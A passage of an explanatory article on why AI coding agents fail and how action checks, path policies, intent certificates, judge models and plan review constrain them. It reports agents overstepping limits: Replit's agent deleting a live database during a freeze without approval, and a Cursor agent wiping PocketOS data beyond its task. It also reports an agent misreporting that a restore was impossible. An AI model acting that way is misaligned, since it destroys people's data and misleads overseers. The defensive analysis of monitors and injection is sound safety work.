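| Peng and colleagues | Failed tasks of 28 agents, 100 tasks each | Rules, with a model for planning and understanding | 0.6 to 10.5 units per agent |
| Nanda and colleagues | About 42,900 sessions, successful or not | Model-based classifiers | None (15.95% did not follow instructions) |
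| *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* | 150 issues | Manual analysis | None |

Even studies that use the same categories could disagree about where a failure starts. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* gives an example in which one planning error leads to four visible defects. A researcher could record four execution faults by counting the defects, or one planning fault by tracing them to their source. The same work warns that a distribution of failures describes the tasks, systems and permissions in one study, and is not a base rate for coding agents in general.

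Where a run first goes wrong also depends on the model. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) used a model to judge the earliest stage at which each unresolved run went wrong. A small model, Nemotron-3 30B, failed to find the right file in more than half of its unresolved runs. When two larger models failed, they had usually found the right lines but written a faulty patch. Some of those failures could still be planning errors, since an agent can find the right lines and choose a bad way to change them.

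A bigger obstacle is that agents often don't write their plans down. The judge that assessed planning for Peng and colleagues could cite only visible messages and actions. It was instructed to lower its confidence when an agent's reasoning was hidden, and the researchers discarded low-confidence verdicts. An agent that reveals less may therefore appear to plan better. Opus 5 received 6.2 planning units in Claude Code and 0.6 in mini-SWE-agent, although it solved 14% of the tasks in both. The judge may have had less to cite in mini-SWE-agent, though it's also possible that the model planned better there.

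If an agent announced that it would deliver only part of the work, the judge also had to treat this as evidence that the agent had misjudged the scope, and usually that its plan was flawed too. Most of the 28 agents have nearly the same score for misunderstanding the task as for bad planning, perhaps because a single sentence often counted as evidence of both. It would have been harder to detect an agent that delivered half the work without saying so.

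People may also disagree about an agent's reasoning. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), which covers research agents rather than coding agents alone, three experts labelled 50 of 800 runs. They agreed more readily about visible contradictions, such as code that conflicts with the report, than about faults in the agent's reasoning. *SWE-EVO* (2025) used a model to label failed coding runs and left the comparison with human judgement to future work.

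Two annotators can agree completely and both be wrong if the trajectory they read lacks the evidence they need. Yang and colleagues examined failures in real use and found that judgements based on trajectories attributed 95.1% of them to the model, although the software that carried the commands had caused more than half. A trajectory doesn't show whether something altered a command on its way to the program that ran it.

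### Three incidents

When an agent destroys data, a planning error and excessive permissions can both contribute, though people tend to blame either the agent or whoever gave it access. The planning error contributed if a sound plan would have avoided the damage under the same permissions, and the excessive permissions contributed if narrower access would have stopped the same plan.

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was trying out a Replit agent that builds applications. Fortune (2025) reported, from his posts, that the agent deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It did this during a freeze meant to prevent any change to live systems, and despite instructions not to proceed without human approval.

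Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it "unacceptable". He wrote that an agent working in development had deleted data from the production database, the one in live use, and that this should never be possible, which amounts to admitting that the agent had excessive permission. The company began automatically separating development and production databases, and said it was working on a mode in which users could plan without putting their code at risk.

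If Lemkin's account of the freeze is right, the agent's plan was also at fault because it dropped a constraint. Masad's reply acknowledged the complaints about the freeze and didn't dispute that account. Why the agent dropped the constraint is much less clear. When Lemkin asked, it replied that it had panicked after its queries came back empty. But the model generated this explanation afterwards, and it may not match whatever led to the command. The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the database, but according to his posts, which LatestLY reproduces, the restoration worked when he tried it.

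The Stack dismissed the affair as a social media storm and criticised Lemkin for believing the agent about the restoration. This is a fair point about how much lasting harm the deletion did, but it doesn't excuse the deletion.

The Financial Times reported that Amazon Web Services suffered a 13-hour interruption in December 2025 after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes. According to The Standard's account of the report, people familiar with the matter said Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

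Amazon published a rebuttal that blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the disruption affected one service, a tool for tracking cloud costs, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers had enquired about it. It also denied the newspaper's claim of a second incident. The safeguards it added included mandatory peer review for production access. flyingpenguin's blog post *AWS in Panic Mode to Coverup AI Caused Outage* argued that Amazon's correction confirmed the core of the story while playing it down.

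Amazon's own account is enough to show that the permissions were excessive. The company argues that the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or with manual work. That is true of the misconfigured role, which explains why a deletion was possible but not why Kiro would have chosen one. Amazon doesn't address the decision that the newspaper described in its rebuttal.

If the newspaper's sources are right, Kiro may have planned far more than its task needed. According to the blog post, the task was to fix a bug. But deleting and rebuilding an environment is a normal way to repair test systems, and neither side's account includes the request, the plan or the trajectory. The planning error is therefore an allegation, whereas Amazon has acknowledged the permission problem.

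PocketOS makes software for car rental companies. Its founder, Jer Crane, said that on 24 April 2026 an agent in the code editor Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database and backups with one request to Railway, its cloud provider. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* says the agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it hit a credentials problem and tried to fix it on its own.

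Crane published the agent's explanation, which Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) quotes. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked whether staging and production shared the storage volume. It also wrote that nobody had asked it to delete anything. This explanation deserves the same caution as the Replit agent's, but this one fits the reported events, since the agent was working in staging and the deletion affected production. On this account, the plan relied on a false assumption and needlessly went beyond the task.

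Business Today instead reports that the agent was doing routine infrastructure work and misinterpreted a command to clean up unused resources. In that version, someone had asked for some kind of deletion, so it is less certain that the agent widened the scope of its task. The agent still made a false assumption, because the production storage was in use.

Jacobs reports in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* that Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the agent's decision. Railway accepted the deletion without asking for confirmation and kept the backups on the same volume as the live data. The agent's access token was intended for a limited function but carried broad permissions. The same plan would have failed if the token had been restricted to staging. Even with the broad token, the agent would have left the data alone if it had checked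 which environments used the volume or asked before deleting it.

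## What checks on individual actions can and cannot catch

Narrower permissions would have stopped the PocketOS deletion, regardless of what the agent guessed about the volume. An action check applies such restrictions to every tool call just before it runs. Because the check doesn't depend on the agent's reasons, it can limit the damage from a bad plan, a planted instruction or a slip. The harm in the cleanup job is harder to catch this way, because every tool call was permissible and the harm was in the code those calls produced.

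### From tool call to decision

*Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes in detail how such a check can work. Fatmi also develops the software of the same name, which sits between an agent and its tools and handles each call in three steps.

First, Faramesh puts the call in a standard form, so that a request to "deploy" the payments service to "production" and a request to "release" it to "prod" produce the same record. The record has seven fields: the actor, the system, the operation, the resource, its parameters, how far the effects could spread, and the context. It leaves out the agent's explanation and reasoning, which change from run to run and which Fatmi doesn't accept as a basis for permission.

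Next, it compares the record with the policy. Some rules depend only on the action, such as a list of allowed operations. Others also depend on the state of the system, such as a spending limit or a cap on the rate of calls. Fatmi writes the decision as

B(A, P, S) ∈ {PERMIT, DEFER, DENY}

where *A* is the standardised action, *P* the policy and *S* the state.

Finally, Faramesh lets permitted calls run, blocks denied ones, and holds deferred ones, usually until a person reviews them. If the person approves a call, Faramesh adds the approval to the state and evaluates the call again, so an approved call can still fail if the policy has changed in the meantime. The tools accept only calls that carry a permit for that exact action.

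If the check crashes, times out or finds no policy, the call doesn't run. Fatmi tested this with 200 timeouts and forced shutdowns, and each ended in a denial or a deferral. A decision typically took about 2 milliseconds. These tests show that the mechanism is fast and consistent, but they used artificial calls on one computer, so they don't measure how well any policy suits real work.

An action check stops a planning error whenever the error leads to a forbidden call. During the Replit freeze, a rule against changing the production database would have prevented the deletion even though the agent's plan had dropped that constraint. A check can also expose an error early. One agent built a website in the wrong place, and a rule confining it to its project folder would have blocked the first misplaced file. A refusal can reveal that an agent is needlessly widening its task, for example when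 an agent speeding up the cleanup job tries to install a new database driver without permission to add packages.

But someone has to write each rule in advance, and Fatmi does not claim that any policy is correct. The guarantees also hold only if every route from the agent to its tools passes through the check.

### When a good plan and a bad plan produce the same action

Suppose two agents work on the cleanup job. One plans to copy the records in large batches, and the other plans to stop copying them. Each opens the same file and saves a new version. If the standard form lists only the agent, the operation and the file, the check receives two identical forms.

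Fatmi argues from this loss of detail that no action check can tell whether an agent's intention is correct. The proof takes three lines. Let I₁ be the sound intention, I₂ the unsound one, and Canon the function that puts an intention in standard form:

1. Canon(I₁) = Canon(I₂) = A, so under the same policy and state the check returns the same decision, B(A, P, S), for both.
2. If that decision is PERMIT, the unsound action runs.
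3. If it is anything else, the check holds up the sound action.

A stricter policy doesn't help, because it applies equally to both agents. Deferring both calls to a person may help, since the person can open the file and ask what the archive is for. But since the check doesn't distinguish the two edits, it would have to defer every edit to that file, and the outcome would depend on how carefully someone reads each one.

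A company can choose whether its action checks err toward blocking safe actions or allowing harmful ones. It can block every request to delete a production database, because a coding agent rarely has a good reason to delete one. Blocking every edit to a source file, however, would make the agent useless. Action checks are therefore strongest when the operation itself is dangerous and weakest for ordinary edits, where the danger depends on the text being written.

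Fatmi calls the correctness of an intention "undecidable" at this point, which overstates the result. In computer science, a question is undecidable if no algorithm can answer it correctly for every input, even with the whole input available. The standard example is whether a given program will ever stop running. Fatmi's proof shows only that the check lacks information. A person couldn't tell the two edits apart from the standardised record alone either, and a very simple program could do it if the record had one more field.

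That field may already exist. The standard form has a place for parameters, and Fatmi writes that any change in an action's meaning should produce a different record. If the parameters include the file's new text, the two edits have different records, and the first line of the proof no longer applies to them. That line still applies to a check that looks only at commands and file paths.

Giving the check the diff is still not enough, because the same diff can be right or wrong. If the company had closed its archive and asked the developer to retire the copying step, deleting that step would be correct. That diff would be identical to the one that destroys records, so the same proof applies with the full text of the edit as *A*. To get both cases right, the check also needs the purpose, or at least a written requirement that every deleted record have a copy in the archive.

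A check that has both the diff and the requirement could in principle reach the right decision, but it would still have to work out whether the new code meets the requirement. The general problem is undecidable in the strict sense, because no algorithm can determine for every possible program whether it always archives a record before deleting it. In practice the check can run tests, prove the property for restricted kinds of code, or ask a model for its opinion. Each of these methods can miss something or fail to give an answer.

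Fatmi deliberately leaves all of this out of Faramesh. A check that interpreted meaning or supervised the agent's reasoning might produce different results for the same call on different days, and an auditor couldn't replay its decisions. This is a reasonable design choice, but it doesn't show that a check that takes more into account is impossible. Fatmi also excludes approving whole plans, which is the job of plan review.

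Four proposals give the check more to work with:

| Proposal | What the check receives besides the call | When the call goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Path policies | Earlier steps in the run and facts about other agents | The estimated risk of breaking a rule is low enough |
| Intent certificates | Limits derived from the user's request | The tool, its input and its predicted effect stay within those limits |
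| Judge models | The description of the task | A second model finds the call consistent with the task |
| Context-to-Execution Integrity | The origin of sensitive values and the exact effect of the call | Trusted sources authorise every part of the same action |

### Policies over the whole path

Some harm appears only in a sequence of actions. An agent may have permission to read a customer database and to send email, but sending an email outside the company just after reading the database may leak data. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) therefore proposes rules that take the agent's earlier steps into account.

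Each of their policies is a function of the agent's identity, the path so far, the proposed next action, and a shared record of facts about all the organisation's agents. It outputs a number from 0 to 1, meant as the probability that the action would break that policy. One policy, for instance, covers data leaving the company. Any attempt to send something outside scores 0.75 if the most sensitive data the agent has read rates 3 on a scale of 4, and 0 if the agent has read nothing sensitive.

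A policy engine then combines the scores π₁, π₂ and so on into one figure:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…

Scores of 0.75 and 0.2, for example, give 1 − 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.8. The organisation sets thresholds that determine whether the engine allows the action, blocks it and ends the task, or steers the agent by adding a hint or asking a person. Ordinary access control is a special case in which the function depends only on the agent and the type of action, not on anything that happened earlier.

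A path policy could have helped at PocketOS by blocking the deletion of any volume until the agent had listed the environments that use it. The policy's author would only need to know that deleting storage without checking what uses it is unwise, and wouldn't have to predict the agent's mistaken guess.

For the cleanup job, a similar rule could require the agent to read the retention policy before it edits the file. Reading the policy might change the plan of an agent that would otherwise not have opened it, but an agent that read the policy and misunderstood it would still satisfy the rule. The order of steps also doesn't distinguish batching from dropping, since both agents read some files, edit one and run the tests. The recorded path includes the input to each step, and therefore the diff, but most of the policies that Kaptein and colleagues list reduce the path to a few facts, such as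 the highest sensitivity level, whether a person has approved, and the number of steps so far.

Kaptein and colleagues present a conceptual framework and report no experiments. Two of the three work at Kyvvu, the company that develops their example implementation. The framework's scores express how serious a concern is. They aren't yet probabilities, because calibrating them would take a large collection of runs in which people had marked the violations. This weakens the formula for combining them. Ten policies that each give a score of 0.1 together produce 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65, which could block an action that raised only a minor concern under each policy. The formula also assumes the policies are independent, so if all ten respond to the same fact, it counts that fact ten times.

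The framework has gaps that matter especially for programming. If an agent writes a script and runs it, the path may record only a single step and none of the operations inside the script. Kaptein and colleagues suggest sandboxes that report each operation separately, but connecting these to the policy engine is still an open problem. An agent can also drift gradually from its task while every step scores below the threshold.

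### Certificates based on the request

An agent's access permissions usually cover everything it may ever need to do, but a single request needs much less. In *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) narrow the permissions for each request with a short-lived record they call an intent certificate.

A server derives the certificate only from the user's own message, not from attached files, web pages or tool results. The certificate lists the types of action that the request calls for and the types it excludes, sets limits on resources and effects, and records how confident the system is in its interpretation. For the request "Show me this period's records and summarize any anomalies," the certificate allows reading and summarising records from that period. The server hides the export tool from the agent for this request, even if the agent has general permission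 to export data.

Hiding tools isn't enough, because an agent can misuse the ones it still has. If a user asks for a new entry of 23.50 and the agent tries to create one of 2,350, it has chosen the right tool but the wrong amount. The server therefore checks each call again. The certificate must allow the type of action and not exclude it, the input must stay within the resource limits, and the predicted effect must stay within the effect limits. If a call fails any of these checks, the server refuses it or asks the user a question. If it passes, the server may run it immediately, turn it into a draft, or ask for confirmation if the action is risky.

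The design guarantees that an agent never exceeds its ordinary access, even if its certificate is badly wrong, because a certificate can only remove permissions. It also guarantees that whatever the agent executes stays within the request, but only if the certificate reflects the request accurately and the server correctly predicts the effects of each call.

The second guarantee was hard to secure. When Zhu and Wang wrote the certificates themselves, the system correctly handled all 74 attack or ambiguous cases in a set of 176 artificial tasks. When three language models wrote the certificates, the models identified the type of action in 73% to 85% of cases but the exact resource limits in only 18% to 58%. For example, a certificate might correctly allow an entry to be created but omit the maximum amount.

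Zhu and Wang then tested the whole system with the same three models, GPT-OSS-120B, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-Next-80B. In 198 attack or ambiguous trials, the system accepted 40 unsafe drafts and executed none of them. In 24 of the 40, the agent had increased an amount and the certificate's limits were missing or too weak to catch it. The other 16 involved misleading tool descriptions.

The system executed no unsafe actions, but it also completed none of the 108 harmless trials, so the result is weaker evidence of safety than it appears. It turned 36 of the harmless trials into drafts for a person to review. Most of the others failed because the models produced malformed calls, not because of a flaw in the certificates. When Zhu and Wang rescored the same trials under stricter limits, the number of unsafe drafts fell from 40 to 0, but useful drafts also fell, from 36 to 15. The three models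 tested are open-weight ones that well-funded teams would no longer choose for this work, so better certificates are probably within reach.

More accurate certificates wouldn't solve the problem with the original cleanup request. Zhu and Wang define intent as what the user expressed, because a server can't enforce an unspoken wish. A perfect certificate for "make the nightly cleanup job finish in under an hour" would allow edits to the job's code and include nothing about the archive. It would therefore allow both the batching edit and the edit that drops the copying, although it could stop the agent from also upgrading the database driver.

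The rewritten request requires a readable copy of every deleted record and could produce a certificate with an archive limit. The server would then have to predict from a diff what the job will do that night, which is much harder than comparing 2,350 with 23.50.

In Zhu and Wang's design, the server issues a new certificate for each stage of a request. If a user asks an agent to find duplicate records, show them and delete the one the user picks, the first certificate covers only finding and showing. The server issues the second after the user has picked a record. This limits how much an early misunderstanding can affect later stages, though deciding when a new subgoal needs fresh permission is a separate problem.

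### A second model as judge

Another option is to have a second language model judge whether a proposed tool call fits the task. *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (Ge, 2026) includes this check as one of four layers of protection, alongside a sandbox, limited permissions for communication between agents, and a log that nobody can alter. This model receives the original task description and the tool call in a fixed prompt and answers ALLOW or BLOCK.

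Ge tested five judge models on 1,081 sample tool calls. The malicious calls came from instructions planted in the agent's input, false entries in its knowledge base, or harmful plugins. The judges stopped 93.0% to 98.5% of calls from the first two sources. For calls from harmful plugins, the judges that kept false alarms at a reasonable level caught 75% to 94%. Smaller classifiers, which only estimate whether one text follows from another, caught less than 10%.

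False alarms are the main drawback. The best single judge that could run locally stopped 98% of malicious calls but also blocked roughly 10% to 20% of legitimate ones. Using two judges in sequence lowered the false alarm rate to between 1.9% and 6.7%, while still stopping about 92% of malicious calls. Even at these rates, a 65-step run would have between one and four wrongful blocks if every step went to the two judges. Ge suggests sending only risky calls to the judge, which would reduce the number of wrongful blocks.

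A judge's usefulness also depends on how common malicious calls are. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 calls and 100 of them are malicious. A judge that stops 92% of malicious calls and blocks 2% of legitimate ones would block 92 malicious calls and 198 legitimate ones, so about two-thirds of its blocks would be mistaken. Ge calculates that with the same 1% share of attacks, only 22.7% of the blocks from even the best local judge would be correct. People who see mostly false warnings may stop taking them seriously.

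Judge models come closest to answering Fatmi's argument, because they can receive both the diff and a statement of what the user wants. But that statement is the task description, which may not mention the archive. A capable model might still flag a change that stops an archiving job from archiving records. Ge's results don't show whether judges do this reliably, because the malicious samples were all attacks rather than honest misreadings of a task. The attackers also knew nothing about the judge and didn't adapt to it, so judges may intercept fewer attacks from a determined opponent.

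Qu and colleagues raise a similar concern about TaskShield, a defence that uses a language model to check each instruction and tool call against the user's stated goal. An attacker may be able to mislead that model as well as the agent. Even without an attacker, a checker that works from the same incomplete task description as the agent may share the agent's wrong assumptions.

The approach also gives up the property Fatmi values most, that identical inputs always produce the same score. Kaptein and colleagues also insist on this, because otherwise nobody can reproduce a decision in an audit. A model's answer may vary from run to run, so they would treat the judge's output as one more step in the agent's path and use a fixed rule to decide what to do with it.

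### Checking where authority comes from

A coding agent has to read bug reports, build logs and comments that strangers may have written. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) addresses the risk that such text gains authority it shouldn't have. For example, a build log can show which file failed, but its text shouldn't count as approval for a change or determine which command the agent runs to alter a production database.

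Context-to-Execution Integrity (CXI) applies three checks to each call. The first covers the fields that determine what the call does, such as the tool, the file path and the approval status. Each value must come from a trusted source or qualify for a narrow exception for that field. For example, trusted code might confirm that a path in a build log points to a real file in the project and then let the agent use it as the path to edit, but the agent couldn't use the same text as an approval or a command.

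The second question is whether somebody or something has authorised the exact effect. For a code change, the effect is defined by the starting version of the project, the files involved, and their old and new contents. The third is whether the call may happen at this point and this many times. CXI ties all three answers to one record of the action, called a manifest. If anything in the action changes after authorisation, the record no longer matches and the call fails. This should also catch a harness that alters a command on its way to the shell, as Claude Code's did on Windows, if it does so after the check.

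Santos-Grueiro tested CXI on 400 programming episodes and recorded four outcomes:

| Outcome | Episodes |
|---|---|
| Task completed safely | 231 |
| Model output that the system couldn't parse | 73 |
| Readable output, but no authorisation for the effect | 61 |
| Change authorised and executed, but task not achieved | 35 |

No value, effect or call got through without authority in any of these episodes. The last row is the most informative about planning errors. Of the 266 changes that the system authorised and executed, 35 (about one in eight) failed to do the job even though they had valid authority for everything they did. Some of those failures may come from faulty code rather than faulty plans, but a check on authority would not stop either kind.

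Santos-Grueiro states that the quality of the work is a separate concern. CXI receives the diff, so it can distinguish batching the copies from dropping them. A validator, which is trusted code that somebody has to write, decides which is acceptable. The validators in the study reject changes such as editing forbidden files or disabling automatic tests. Neither version of the cleanup job does anything like that, so both would pass unless somebody added a rule about the archive.

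CXI also gives only partial protection against misleading context. Suppose the agent reads an old comment saying that the archive has closed, and so removes the copying step. CXI would prevent the comment from determining which tool the agent uses or counting as an approval. But the content of a code change may legitimately depend on comments, bug reports and logs, because tasks often come from them. The comment can still lead the agent to write the wrong code.

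### Four properties for resisting attacks

CXI covers part of what Qu and colleagues call "intent-to-execution integrity", which they propose as a counterpart to the standard of correctness for compilers. They trace attacks on agents to the untrusted data an agent reads and the untrusted tools it runs. They argue that a secure agent needs four properties at once.

**Instruction Integrity** requires every action to trace to an instruction from an authenticated user. If a user asks for a summary of an email and the email contains an instruction to forward all files, the agent must not forward them. A user can authorize the agent to follow instructions from another source, such as a recipe on a web page, but only within the scope of the user's request.

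**Data Flow Integrity** requires that sensitive data not reach unauthorised destinations. An agent that reads a password while debugging must not include that password in a report to a teammate, even though the user asked for the report.

**Tool Integrity** requires every component to do only what it declares. An add-on for generating images violates this if it also reads the user's login keys.

**Judgment Integrity** concerns the conclusions an agent draws from what it reads. Let *q* be the user's request, *d* the untrusted data that the agent has to read, and *J(q, d)* the agent's decision. Let *δ* be added material that is irrelevant to the task, which means that it doesn't change the correct answer. The agent has Judgment Integrity if, for every such *δ*,

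J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

where ⊕ stands for inserting the material into the data. If an agent reviews a scientific paper and somebody adds a sentence claiming that leading experts admire it, the review should stay the same. The sentence gives no order and triggers no forbidden call, so a check on tool calls would find nothing to stop.

Qu and colleagues argue that the four properties together are sufficient. At each step, an agent reasons about data, constructs an action or executes one. An attacker has to corrupt one of these, and at least one property protects each. None of the defences they examined provides all four properties. CaMeL, which derives its tool calls from the user's request, fully provides Instruction Integrity and Data Flow Integrity but neither of the others. Progent, which applies programmable rules to tool calls much as an action check does, provides only partial Instruction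 Integrity and does not protect the agent's judgement.

Because the properties are meant to stop attacks, an agent can satisfy the formula and still make a mistake that no attack caused. Suppose it reads the cleanup request, wrongly concludes that only speed matters and decides to remove the copying. If somebody adds an irrelevant comment to the code and the agent makes the same decision, both sides of the equation are "remove the copying", so the formula holds.

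An agent that made the correct decision for every possible input would satisfy the formula, because irrelevant material by definition doesn't change the correct decision. But an agent can also satisfy the formula while making wrong decisions, because the formula compares the agent's decision only with another decision by the same agent, not with what the user wanted. For example, an agent that removed the copying step whatever it read would pass every time.

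## Reviewing the plan before work begins

An action check would allow the damaging edit in the cleanup job because it is a permitted change to a file. Someone who reads the agent's plan can object before the agent makes the edit, provided the plan mentions it. Rejecting a step at that point means changing a sentence in the plan rather than undoing code or recovering data.

### From exploration to permission

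Claude Code, Cursor, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot and Codex all offer a plan mode, in which the agent investigates and writes a plan before it changes the project. In Cursor's *Plan Mode*, the agent asks questions, researches the code and writes a plan. The developer then edits the plan and clicks a button to start the work. The other tools work in much the same way.

In the cleanup job, the agent would read the code and logs and find that copying takes 2 hours 20 minutes. It could then ask about anything the code doesn't explain. According to Google's *Plan Mode* documentation, Gemini CLI discusses its findings with the developer and waits for agreement on an approach before it writes the formal plan.

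The plan is usually a Markdown file, which is plain text with simple marks for headings and lists. The developer can send comments to the agent or edit the steps directly. In Gemini CLI, a developer can type a question beside a step, and the agent revises the plan and presents it again. In the code editor VS Code, reviewers must submit or clear their comments before they can approve a plan, according to Microsoft's *Plan work with agents in VS Code*.

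When developers approve a plan, they usually also decide how closely to supervise the agent as it carries the plan out. Anthropic's Claude Code puts both decisions in one menu. Developers can approve the plan and let a second model check the later actions, approve it and confirm each edit themselves, or send the agent back to planning. Shift+Tab normally switches modes, but it approves the plan while this menu is open, so a developer could approve a plan by accident. VS Code also lets developers approve a plan without starting the work, which gives them time to show it to a colleague.

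An optional setting in Claude Code lets the developer clear the planning discussion when approving the plan. Any condition the developer mentioned in chat is then lost unless the plan includes it. Anthropic's *Claude Code plan mode as the default starting point*, a lesson for engineers, recommends revising a plan until an engineer who never saw the conversation could implement the change from it.

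### Which tools enforce read-only planning

An agent that edits code while it is supposed to be planning has skipped the review. A harness can prevent this by blocking tool calls that would change anything, or it can just instruct the model not to make them.

Many products do some of each. GitHub describes Copilot's plan agent as using read-only tools. The Japanese technology company Classmethod looked at the agent's definition in VS Code and found no editing tool (*計画→実行のVS Code Planエージェント。カスタムエージェントの参照実装としても使えます*). Continue, a coding assistant, also filters the available tools in its plan mode (*What is Plan mode?*). AgentScope, a framework for building agents, can let an agent use the command line while planning, and its documentation calls the resulting guarantee "softer". OpenAI tells Codex users who want to plan without making changes to switch to a separate read-only setting (*Agent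 approvals & security*).

| Tool | What the software enforces during planning | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | Only listed tools run, and the agent can write only plan files | Users can add exceptions |
| Copilot in VS Code | The plan agent has no editing tool | Depends on what other tools it has |
| Continue | No file changes and no terminal commands | All tools from connected outside services |
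| Claude Code | No edits before approval | Terminal sessions with bypass permissions available |
| AgentScope, with the command line allowed | No use of the editing tools | Commands that change files |
| Codex | The operating system blocks writes in read-only mode | The user has to select that mode |

Gemini CLI has the clearest arrangement of these. Its policy engine blocks every tool that isn't on the allowed list, and approvals the developer gave during ordinary work don't carry over into planning.

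Accounts differ on whether Claude Code can edit files during planning. *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?* (2025), a developer's blog post, found that the editing tools stayed available. As far as its author could tell, only instructions and recurring reminders kept the agent from using them on the project. Anthropic's current documentation says edits are blocked until approval, except in terminal sessions where the developer has made it possible to bypass permission prompts. Either the product has changed since the post or the author missed a check. Anthropic's lesson tells engineers that Claude cannot edit files until they accept the plan, and doesn't mention the exception.

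Cursor users have reported failures in Plan Mode. In *Better access management when agent in different mode*, Arya_Bhatt described persuading the agent to write files in Plan Mode, and a forum reply said the mode would now allow edits only to Markdown files. In another thread, *Plan mode triggers code changes*, a reply apparently from Cursor's staff acknowledged that the mode didn't reliably stay read-only, especially in long conversations. In *GPT-5.3 Codex Spark jumps over Plan mode*, the user had answered "Yes" when the model asked about running the plan, which probably started the work. The reply suggested adding another written instruction as a workaround but conceded that this didn't fix the cause. The threads are undated, so Cursor may have since fixed these problems.

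Even strict enforcement doesn't guarantee that anyone reads the plan. When a script runs Gemini CLI without a person present, the software approves the plan automatically and switches to a mode that carries out the steps without asking. The agent still explores before it edits, but nobody reviews its plan unless the company adds its own check.

### What a plan needs to contain

Anthropic's lesson recommends asking for a plan that names the files to change, the order of the work and the tests that will verify the result. Its sample plan adds a web page where customers can see the status of an insurance claim. The plan also lists a risk: the existing claims system accepts only 50 requests a second, so the new page must store answers for reuse.

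From these items, a reviewer can see where the agent will work and how it will check that the work is finished. The reviewer might still miss the loss of the archive, because the agent could list the right file, a sensible order and a passing test and still remove the copying step.

A plan should therefore also state its assumptions and whether the agent has checked them. It should describe how the change will affect the running system, including anything the software will stop doing. It should list the conditions that must still hold after the change, so that the reviewer can notice if one is missing. It should also give the steps for restoring the earlier state if the change goes wrong. Google suggests that a company could give Gemini CLI special instructions for database migrations, so that those plans include data safety checks and a rollback strategy.

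Developers' saved plans often leave some of this out. In *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools*, Abubakar, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues (2026) searched 36,710 software projects on GitHub on 14 May 2026 for Markdown files in the folders where Claude Code, Cursor and Gemini plans would normally go. They found 85 plans in ten projects. The plans averaged 876 words, and the longest had 5,227.

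Two researchers sorted the plans by purpose and their main sections by the information they contained. Working independently, they agreed on 77% to 82% of the labels, depending on the type, and then discussed the rest. Their categories can be set beside the items above:

| Item | Anthropic's sample plan | Nearest category, with number of plans out of 85 |
|---|---|---|
| Files to change | Yes | Files and locations, 46 |
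| Order of work | Yes | Implementation steps, 54 |
| Assumptions | No | Project context, 29 |
| Effects | In part, under risks | None |
| Things that must not change | No | Design constraints and decisions, 21 |
| Proof of completion | Yes | Testing and validation, 40 |
| Way back | No | None |

The remaining categories were architecture and design (26 plans), tooling and build configuration (20), analysis and findings (18) and task breakdown (13).

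Abubakar and colleagues suggest that a plan is probably underspecified if it lacks implementation steps, files and locations, or testing and validation. Only 40 of the 85 plans have a section on testing, so at least 45 fall short. Each section received only one label, however, so some of these plans may mention tests in sections labeled as something else.

The two gaps in the last column also need careful interpretation. The researchers built their categories mainly from headings that appeared in at least two projects, so a rollback section in only one project might not have become a category. A plan may also omit constraints because another document contains them. In Anthropic's *The AI-Native SDLC playbook*, for example, a separate file states the purpose of the insurance page work and its constraints, including a ban on adding personal data to customers' sessions. A reviewer who receives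 only the plan wouldn't see that ban.

The sample is also lopsided. One project supplied 66 of the 85 plans, and one developer contributed 67 across two related projects. The sample includes only published plans, so it misses any that stayed on developers' computers or were deleted before the search. The study can't show whether anyone reviewed the plans or how good the resulting code was.

### The cleanup plan in a form that someone can review

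Suppose the agent has received the original request, "make the nightly cleanup job finish in under an hour". Its first plan is "Remove redundant disk operations, run the tests and open a pull request." A busy developer could easily approve this. The same bad plan is much harder to miss when the agent has to fill in every item:

- **Files to change:** the cleanup job's main file.
- **Order of work:** remove the step that copies expired records to the archive, run the tests, open a pull request.
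- **Assumptions:** nobody needs new copies in the archive. Not checked.
- **Effects:** the run time falls from three hours to 40 minutes. Expired records no longer reach the archive before the job deletes them.
- **Must not change:** which records the job deletes from the main database.
- **Proof:** a trial run takes less than an hour and leaves no expired records in the main database. No test covers the archive.
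- **Way back:** reverting the commit restores the copying step, but not the records deleted in the meantime.

A reviewer who has never heard of the retention duty can still ask why a request for speed would make deletions permanent. The reviewer can see from the line about effects that the archive would be lost, and from the last line that simply reverting the code wouldn't restore it.

An unspoken condition is easier to find by asking the agent "What does this job do today that it will no longer do?" than by reading its list of things that must not change, because the agent fills that list with conditions it already knows. It can answer the question by comparing the existing code with its proposal, even if it doesn't know why the archive exists.

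After the developer rejects the plan, the agent might propose copying many batches at once. The new plan would have to reduce copying time to under 20 minutes and list the unverified assumption that the archive can accept that many connections. The first step could be a timed trial with test records. Evidence that the job worked would include a readable archive copy of every deleted record. For the first week, the job could move expired records to a holding area instead of deleting them. The developer can question each choice before the agent changes the nightly job.

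### Automated review of whole plans

A program can also review plans, which avoids the problem of reviewer fatigue. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes checking the intended sequence of steps before any of them runs. The path policies that Kaptein and colleagues proposed instead assess the next action in light of earlier ones. A path policy can stop an agent from emailing confidential data that it has already read, whereas a whole-plan check could reject a plan to read and email the data before the agent opens it.

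The architecture has five "planes", or areas of control. A reasoning plane makes decisions, and the network, identity, endpoint (the machine on which the action runs) and data planes enforce them. The reasoning plane can intervene at seven points in an agent's work. The earliest is plan formation, when it examines the plan's combined effects and checks whether the people and agents involved have enough authority for all of it.

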